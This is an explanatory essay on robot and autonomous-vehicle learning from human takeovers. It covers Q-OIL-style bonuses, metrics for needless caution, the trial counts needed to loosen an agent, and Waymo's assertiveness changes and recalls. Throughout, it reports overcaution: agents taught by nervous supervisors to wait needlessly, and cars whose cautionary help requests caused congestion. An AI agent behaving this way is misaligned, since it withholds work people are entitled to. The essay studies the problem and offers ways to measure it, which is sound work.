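The bonus fades without a schedule because the system samples its stored experience evenly. As takeovers become rare, corrections make up less of that experience, and the optimistic estimate approaches the task estimate. A nervous supervisor may never let takeovers become rare, but this would do little harm at the junction. If we rescale the rewards so that a successful turn earns 1, turning is worth 0.79 and waiting is worth 0.5, which the bonus can raise to 0.525 at most. The car therefore still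 rates turning higher even if the supervisor stops nine turns in ten, as long as it has experienced enough completed turns to learn their value. A takeover penalty above about 0.03 on this scale would stop the same car from turning.

The push to copy corrections is more worrying, because its weight stays at about 0.1 throughout training. Reduced to one choice between turning and waiting, Q-OIL maximises

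P(turn) × 0.79 + P(wait) × 0.525 + 0.1 × ln P(wait)

The best policy under this formula waits with probability 0.1 / (0.79 − 0.525), or about 38%. Without the bonus it would still wait 34% of the time, but without the copying term it would never wait. Real policies choose among continuous movements, so these percentages are only illustrative. But a developer with a nervous supervisor should probably drop the copying term once the agent can do the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that Q-OIL still did well without the term, though including it made learning faster and steadier on a longer task.

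### Results with and without the bonus

One of the baselines, BC+RL, has the same task reward and copying term as Q-OIL but no bonus, so the gap between them measures what the bonus adds. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared them on two-armed robots that started from a pretrained policy:

| Task | Full success, BC+RL | Full success, Q-OIL | Training time under human control, BC+RL | Training time under human control, Q-OIL |
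|---|---|---|---|---|
| putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| pouring coffee beans into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The coffee figures come from only 10 trials per method, and the backpack figures from 30. Q-OIL was tested on a single real arm, which had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than the baselines', with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on that arm.

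In simulation, four people supervised six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in all. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, learned something, while HIL-SERL and RLIF learned almost nothing in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. HIL-SERL probably failed because it had so few steps, since it did well with hours of practice. HG-DAgger was competitive when a simulated supervisor made perfect corrections. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the least skilled supervisors.

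These results show that Q-OIL works even when corrections are clumsy. The people in the study mostly stepped in when the arm stopped making progress, so the results don't show how well it works with risk-averse supervisors. Nobody has yet tested it with a supervisor who regularly stops good actions.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward

It is hard to tell how much of HIL-SERL's advantage over imitation comes from its reward. On most tasks it had about as much human help as HG-DAgger, the imitation method, but it also learned from the robot's own failures, which HG-DAgger does not train on. Its shorter task times are easier to attribute to the reward, because the discount makes an early success worth more, while imitation gives no credit for finishing sooner.

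*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, provides cleaner evidence. It describes RECAP, a way to improve a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot loses 1 point per step until it succeeds, and a large additional amount if it fails. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team ran two rounds of 300 attempts in which nobody took over to correct the robot, and throughput, the number of successes per hour, rose by 50%. For assembling boxes, throughput doubled after two rounds that mixed unaided attempts with corrected ones, so we can't tell how much of that gain was due to the reward.

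Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and can't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. RECAP still labels every correction as good, whatever its estimated value, so it would also label a needless wait as good. Its value estimate is also on-policy, because it averages the outcomes of the recorded runs. If a supervisor interrupts a good movement and finishes the job slowly, the lost time lowers the movement's estimated value. A developer who expects precautionary takeovers should use the value estimate to label corrections too, and consider an off-policy estimate.

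A later method from the same company trains a small network to adjust the large model's movements at the hardest part of a task. Like RIFT, it keeps the new policy near the old one, but it also rewards success, which can move the new policy away from the old one. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation with corrections matched the method's success rate at plugging in an Ethernet cable, but gained much less speed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 228 steps for the original model, 146 for people operating the robot remotely, and 66, or about 1.3 seconds, for the trained policy. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration, so a policy that only copied those demonstrations would have had no examples of such speed.

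A reward alone doesn't guarantee this. HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of decisions the agent makes before it receives its only reward.

Part of a gain in throughput can also come simply from moving faster. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), training on outcomes after a round of corrections barely changed success, from 57 to 58 of 60 attempts, but raised throughput on all three tasks. However, the imitating policy always ran at normal speed. For opening a microwave, a fixed double speed gave about 151 successes an hour, compared with 132 for a speed controller trained on rewards. The full method, which also used rewards to refine the robot's path, did better than both. A developer should therefore compare a reward-trained agent with a sped-up imitator before attributing all the improvement to the reward.

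### Hint, limit or cost

With a separate task reward, a takeover can play three roles in training:

| Role | Effect on training | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | the correction earns a small bonus or extra weight | the agent rarely succeeds unaided and corrections are roughly right | the agent picks up habits from the correction |
| Hard limit | the takeover prevents an action but doesn't change the reward | a mistake could cause serious harm | the agent never learns to refuse the action itself |
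| Adjustable cost | each takeover subtracts a chosen amount | takeovers use up people's time or reveal harm that the reward omits | doing nothing becomes the best policy |

A hint helps a robot arm that can't yet find the slot for a memory card, but it is of little use at the junction, where the car can already wait. A safety driver in real traffic must be able to impose a hard limit, even if the developer thinks the driver is too nervous. But if that limit disappears after training, something else must keep the car from taking the gap with the motorcycle, such as a reward that counts collisions properly or a modest penalty for takeovers.

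The developer should base the penalty for a takeover on something measurable. If a takeover uses remote-operator time worth half a point, the penalty should be 0.5, well below the break-even penalty of 2.9 for a supervisor who stops half the turns.

Zhao and colleagues combine a hint with a limit. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, train the robot on a task reward but restrict how far it may move away from what people do:

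distance between the robot's action and the average human action ≤ κ × spread of the human actions

The constant κ sets how strict the restriction is. The robot has to stay close to what people do where they act consistently, but it can follow the reward where their actions vary. This method reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. However, people may be consistently overcautious. A supervisor who brakes at every gap acts almost the same way every time, so the restriction would be tightest where the car most needs to depart from that habit.

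*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps HIL-SERL's reward and learning rule, and adds an automatic helper that can guide the arm back to a demonstrated path or run a programmed routine. The adjustable penalty applies to the helper, which loses points for each call for help and for prolonged control. Too high a penalty would therefore leave the arm with less help, but wouldn't reward it for idling, because the arm's own reward doesn't change. A person can still take over as an outside safety limit, although the system also learns from what that person does.

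Lin and colleagues also reserve stretches of practice in which the helper doesn't intervene, so that its help doesn't hide what the arm can do alone. Across five tasks, their method succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. People were in control 0.77% of the time, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. The unassisted stretches would be useful in any training with takeovers, as long as failure has minor consequences.

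### What a success signal can leave out

A supervisor may be protecting something that the reward doesn't measure. In the coffee task, Teegavarapu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if at least half the beans ended up in the beaker. A person who took over to prevent a spill would have been right to, but the takeover would count as needless under this reward as long as half the beans went in. Xu and colleagues' robot learned to press on the Ethernet connector and wiggle it when it didn't fit at first. This strategy was fast, and they describe it as one that no demonstration contained, but their reward didn't measure wear on the connector.

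At the junction, the omission could be deadly. Suppose the car earns 1 for getting across and 0 for a collision, with γ at 0.99. Turning now takes 10 steps and waiting for a bigger gap takes 50:

- Turn in front of the motorcycle: 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81
- Wait: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The car would turn despite a 10% chance of hitting the motorcycle, and would accept any risk up to 33%. Under this reward, a collision is no worse than never arriving.

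RECAP's form of reward can fix this because the developer chooses the penalty for failure. If the car loses 1 point per step, turning saves 40 points, so the car will turn whenever the risk is below 40 divided by the penalty. To make it refuse gaps riskier than the 2.4% in the original example, the developer has to set the penalty at 1,680. The developer also has to define failure carefully. Amin and colleagues had people rate each attempt on several aspects of quality, then combined the ratings into one label. For one T-shirt task, they counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After training without corrections, the robot met that standard 97% of the time.

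A success label can also miss discomfort, since a passenger who dislikes an abrupt turn may still arrive on time. Before discarding takeovers that look needless by that label, a developer should ask the supervisors what they were trying to prevent.

### When the supervisor stops every attempt

Off-policy learning can correct for interruptions only if some attempts go through. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, under the theory, the chance of an interruption can approach 100% over time but never reach it, because an agent that is always interrupted couldn't learn the best policy. Q-learning is also guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent explores enough.

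If a supervisor stops every turn, the car has no record of what a completed turn is worth. Its neural network will still estimate a value, based on situations it treats as similar. The car might undervalue ordinary gaps and keep waiting, or it might treat the gap with the motorcycle like an ordinary one. Neither Q-OIL's bonus nor its second estimate can fix this, because both estimates lack experience of completed turns.

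Allowing a few turns may not be enough. If the supervisor lets through one turn in 20, the car has to attempt 4,000 to complete the 200 or so that a developer needs to judge the risk. The completed turns must also resemble the ones the supervisor stops, because a supervisor who allows only the safest turns will make turning look safer than it is.

In a simulator, the developer can switch the supervisor off for randomly chosen attempts and let the car finish them. On the road, a less cautious supervisor could allow more turns into gaps that replays have shown to be safe. For gaps that nobody can safely test, the developer should keep the limit after training, because the car's value estimate there is only a guess.

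## Testing a trained agent for needless caution

The takeover rate is the easiest measure to use when testing a trained agent because it is already in the log, and developers often read a fall as progress. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps coding agents recover from their own mistakes. In a live trial, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the system was on, which the paper presents as a sign of greater autonomy. That interpretation is plausible because failed tool calls also dropped, from 5.29% to 5.07%. Without a second such measure, fewer interventions could just mean that the agent was attempting less.

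After three rounds of copying an uneasy supervisor's corrections, the car at the junction turned at a fifth of gaps instead of half. A supervisor who stops 30% of turns would then make six takeovers per 100 gaps instead of 15, a drop of 60%, although the car had become worse at its task. The supervisor would still stop 30% of the turns the car starts, so a developer should report that rate too. But even that rate would fall if the car learned to start only the turns that look safest. Both figures also fall when supervisors stop paying attention, or when an employer who wants a good number tells them to intervene less.

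### Four measures to report together

A better test reports task completion, time taken, needless stops or requests for help, and harm. Suppose a developer runs three cars through 1,000 simulated gaps each. At 900 of them, turning carries the usual 1% risk. At the other 100, a motorcycle behind the van raises the risk to 10%. Turning takes 10 seconds. Waiting for a bigger gap takes 50 seconds and is always safe. The sensible car turns at every ordinary gap and waits when there is a motorcycle. The timid car also waits when there is a motorcycle, but turns at only a fifth of the ordinary gaps. The rash car turns at every gap.

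| Average result over 1,000 gaps | Sensible | Timid | Rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings without a collision | 99.1% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Time per crossing | 14 s | 43 s | 10 s |
| Needless waits | 0 | 720 | 0 |
| Collisions | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| Takeovers, if a supervisor stopped 30% of ordinary turns and all turns in front of motorcycles | 270 | 54 | 370 |
| Value per gap | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The timid car has the lowest value of the three, but it does best on completion, collisions and takeovers. Only its crossing time and needless waits show that it is too cautious. Completion is a more useful measure with a time limit. If a crossing has to finish within 30 seconds, the timid car's completion rate drops to 18% and the sensible car's to 89%.

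To count needless waits, the developer needs replays that show whether turning would have been better. Developers of software agents sometimes use easier counts that don't measure the same thing. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate phones. Its "goal achievement rate" is the share of steps that the agent carries out, and its "over-intervention rate" is the share of steps at which the safeguard calls in a further check, whether or not the step needed one. An agent could score well on both without completing any task.

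*HALO* (2026) comes closer. It tests software agents that decide for themselves when to help, and it records doing too little and doing too much as separate errors. In both a pair of Qwen models and a pair of Gemini models, one model acted about 28 percentage points more often than the other. Human judges found the more active Qwen model's choices acceptable 14 points more often than the other's. For the more active Gemini model, acceptable choices were 15 points less frequent and errors of doing too much were 22 points more frequent. How often an agent acts therefore can't show whether it is too cautious.

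A test should also count the harm that hesitation causes. A California State Assembly background paper cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation into hard braking by Cruise, a robotaxi company, after several rear-end collisions. The 58% figure doesn't show how many of the crashes followed needless braking, but a test that counted only what the car ran into would miss crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

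### Comparing cautious and bold supervisors

These measures can show that an agent is too cautious, but not that it learned this from takeovers. For that, a developer can train copies of one agent under different supervisors:

1. Give each supervisor an identical copy of the starting agent.
2. Assign the supervisors at random to two payment schemes. One deducts far more for a missed takeover than for a needless one, to make people cautious. The other deducts about the same for both.
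3. Show everyone the same simulated gaps, and stop after the same number.
4. Retrain every copy with the same rule and settings.
5. Test the copies on new gaps, with nobody supervising, and record all four measures.
6. Adjust how much risk the copies accept until both groups cause equal harm, then compare their times.

Random assignment matters because naturally cautious people may also be less experienced, and the developer could mistake the effect of poor corrections for the effect of caution.

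In step 3, the developer should give both supervisors the same number of gaps, not the same number of corrections. Suppose each car begins with the original ten turns and ten waits in its data and starts 50 turns over the next 100 gaps. A cautious supervisor stops 25 of these and a bold one stops five. If the cars copy only the corrections, the cautious supervisor's car will then turn at 22% of gaps and the bold supervisor's car at 40%. If the developer instead kept the bold supervisor working until they had made 25 corrections, both cars would turn at 22%, and the difference would disappear. In practice, a bold supervisor's corrections would also cluster on riskier gaps, so it is worth running both versions to separate the effect of the number of corrections from the effect of their content.

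Step 6 is needed because a faster car that has more collisions isn't clearly better. If both groups take equally long once their harm is equal, the cautious supervisors only changed how much risk the car accepts, and the developer can change that back. If the cautious group's cars are still slower, they are hesitating in ways that prevent no harm.

Bold supervisors may take over later than cautious ones, which could distort the test. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* reports weaker results from late takeovers, so the bold supervisors' cars might do badly because of the delay alone. The developer should record how late each takeover came and compare takeovers with similar delays.

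Supervisors should also not share a robot during the test, because each would react to a robot that the others had helped to train. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) ran a simulated delivery task with and without one user's corrections, using the same random numbers in both runs. Removing that user changed where and why the others intervened by more than a rerun with new training seeds did, but didn't detectably change how many corrections they made. The same method, paired runs with a rerun to measure noise, would suit a comparison of cautious and bold supervisors.

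No published study seems to have made this comparison with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that studies with real users are slow to reproduce, and Luo and colleagues compared their intervention strategies mainly in simulation. *AutoIntervene* compared people's choices of when to switch control with an automatic rule, not with the choices of bolder people.

The closest study is *I3L* (2026), in which three operators each trained a robot arm to hang mugs, over three rounds of 25 attempts. The share of time under human control fell for all three, from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. But the operators differed in experience, and nobody measured their attitudes to risk. The comparison also reports only takeovers and takeover-free attempts, so a robot that had become timid could have produced the same trend.

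### How many trials it takes to loosen an agent

If the test does find needless caution, the developer will want to loosen the agent, and needs evidence that this is safe. Turning beats waiting while the risk is below 5/210, or about 2.4%. If the risk were exactly that, the chance of n turns without a collision would be (1 − 5/210)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower, the developer needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

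n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 5/210) ≈ 124.3

So 125 trials without a collision are enough. However, a car with a true risk of 1%, which should be turning, gets through 125 trials without a collision only 0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 28% of the time. A developer who required a collision-free record would reject such a car nearly three times in four, so the requirement would itself be needlessly cautious.

More trials, with some collisions allowed, make the test fairer:

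| Simulated trials | Collisions allowed | Chance that a car with a 1% risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0 | 28% |
| 198 | 1 | 41% |
| 550 | 7 | about 81% |

Each row gives 95% confidence, while the earlier rough figure of 200 turns with two collisions gives about 86%. The developer has to choose a row before starting, and can't keep repeating a failed test on the same car. A car with a 2.4% risk passes the 125-trial test 5% of the time, but has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

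A simulator can run 550 trials easily, but graver harms demand far more. The break-even risk shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, and the number of clean trials is about three divided by that risk:

| Loss from one accident | Break-even risk | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 42 | 125 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 402 | about 1,200 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 4,002 | about 12,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 in 400,002 | about 1.2 million |

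If each car met 20 such gaps a day, 100 cars would need 600 days to complete the last row. Simulation is quicker, but its results depend on whether the simulator reproduces accidents correctly, which is hard to check because they are rare.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for road deaths, using a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises it, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than this benchmark. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

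Waymo has since reached that scale. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same, and making the cars bolder would change it. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult.

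Some of the old evidence may still be useful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with cautious assumptions about what developers already know. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this approach to a car that moves to a new setting. In its worked example, the car completes 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure. Confidence in its safety is then 84.4% if it has no earlier record, and 89.9% if it also completed 1,000 scenarios in the old setting without a failure. More scenarios in the old setting add almost nothing to that confidence. The gain also depends on believing that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one, which is hard to assume when the car has been changed to take smaller gaps.

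### Loosening in stages

Since no affordable number of trials can rule out the gravest harms, the developer should limit how much harm a mistake could do while evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". Exposure starts small and grows as safe operation improves a deliberately pessimistic prediction of how long the car will run without failure. At the junction, the stages could be:

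1. Freeze the software and choose one limit to relax, such as the smallest gap the car may accept.
2. Run the simulated trials, with a separate set of hidden motorcycles to check that the car still refuses those gaps.
3. Relax the limit for a few cars in light traffic, with supervisors who can stop any turn.
4. Add cars, then heavier traffic, then remove the supervisors, making each change only after a number of turns set in advance.
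5. Return the whole fleet to the previous stage after any injury, or if near misses reach a number set in advance. Find the cause and repeat step 2 before trying again.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than collisions. Suppose the previous stage had one near miss per 100 turns, and the developer decides to go back if the next 1,000 turns produce 17 or more. The developer would then go back about 3% of the time if the rate hasn't changed, and about 78% of the time if it has doubled. The developer should also keep the supervisors' takeovers from step 3 out of training until someone has sorted them. A bolder car will make the supervisors uneasy, and training on all their takeovers could undo the change.

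California's 2026 rules use stages too. A company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can get a driverless permit. Even 50,000 miles without a collision would show only that the car has fewer than one collision per 16,700 miles, so the minimum can catch common faults but not rare ones. The state can also now restrict a company by cutting its fleet, area or hours or requiring a person in the car. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

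### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo made its robotaxis bolder in 2025. In June, its product director David Margines said that assertive driving makes a car more predictable to other people and that the change had made the cars safer. SFist (2025) had not seen the data behind the safety claim. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, as saying that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic. Neither article attributes the earlier caution to training on takeovers.

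One San Francisco rider told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown and now takes them there without a problem. A pedestrian described a car that accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it, and police stopped another car after an illegal U-turn. These anecdotes suggest that the cars became more useful and less polite, but they can't show how much the risk changed.

In the same period, Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, some that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software classed them as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no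 collisions. The filing doesn't connect the fault with the assertive driving programme, but it shows how a rule against being in the way can override a good reason to stay still.

Waymo had updated the software on all 3,067 cars by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

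Waymo also loosened its rules on when its cars ask for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution", and that the requests piled up and added to congestion. Waymo then updated the cars to cross such junctions more decisively. But asking for help doesn't guarantee safety. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

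Waymo's freeway service is a practical example of going back. Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. After 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May 2026, it withdrew its cars from freeways until it could update the software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Service returned gradually from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure, and six days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

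By Waymo's own figures, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers. These figures combine many software versions and kinds of road, so we can't tell from them whether the bolder versions are safer than the cautious ones, or whether the cars now handle construction zones.

California will lift the freeway restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The evidence needed depends on how often the cars used to fail. If they had entered one in every 1,000 closures they met (an invented figure), Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.
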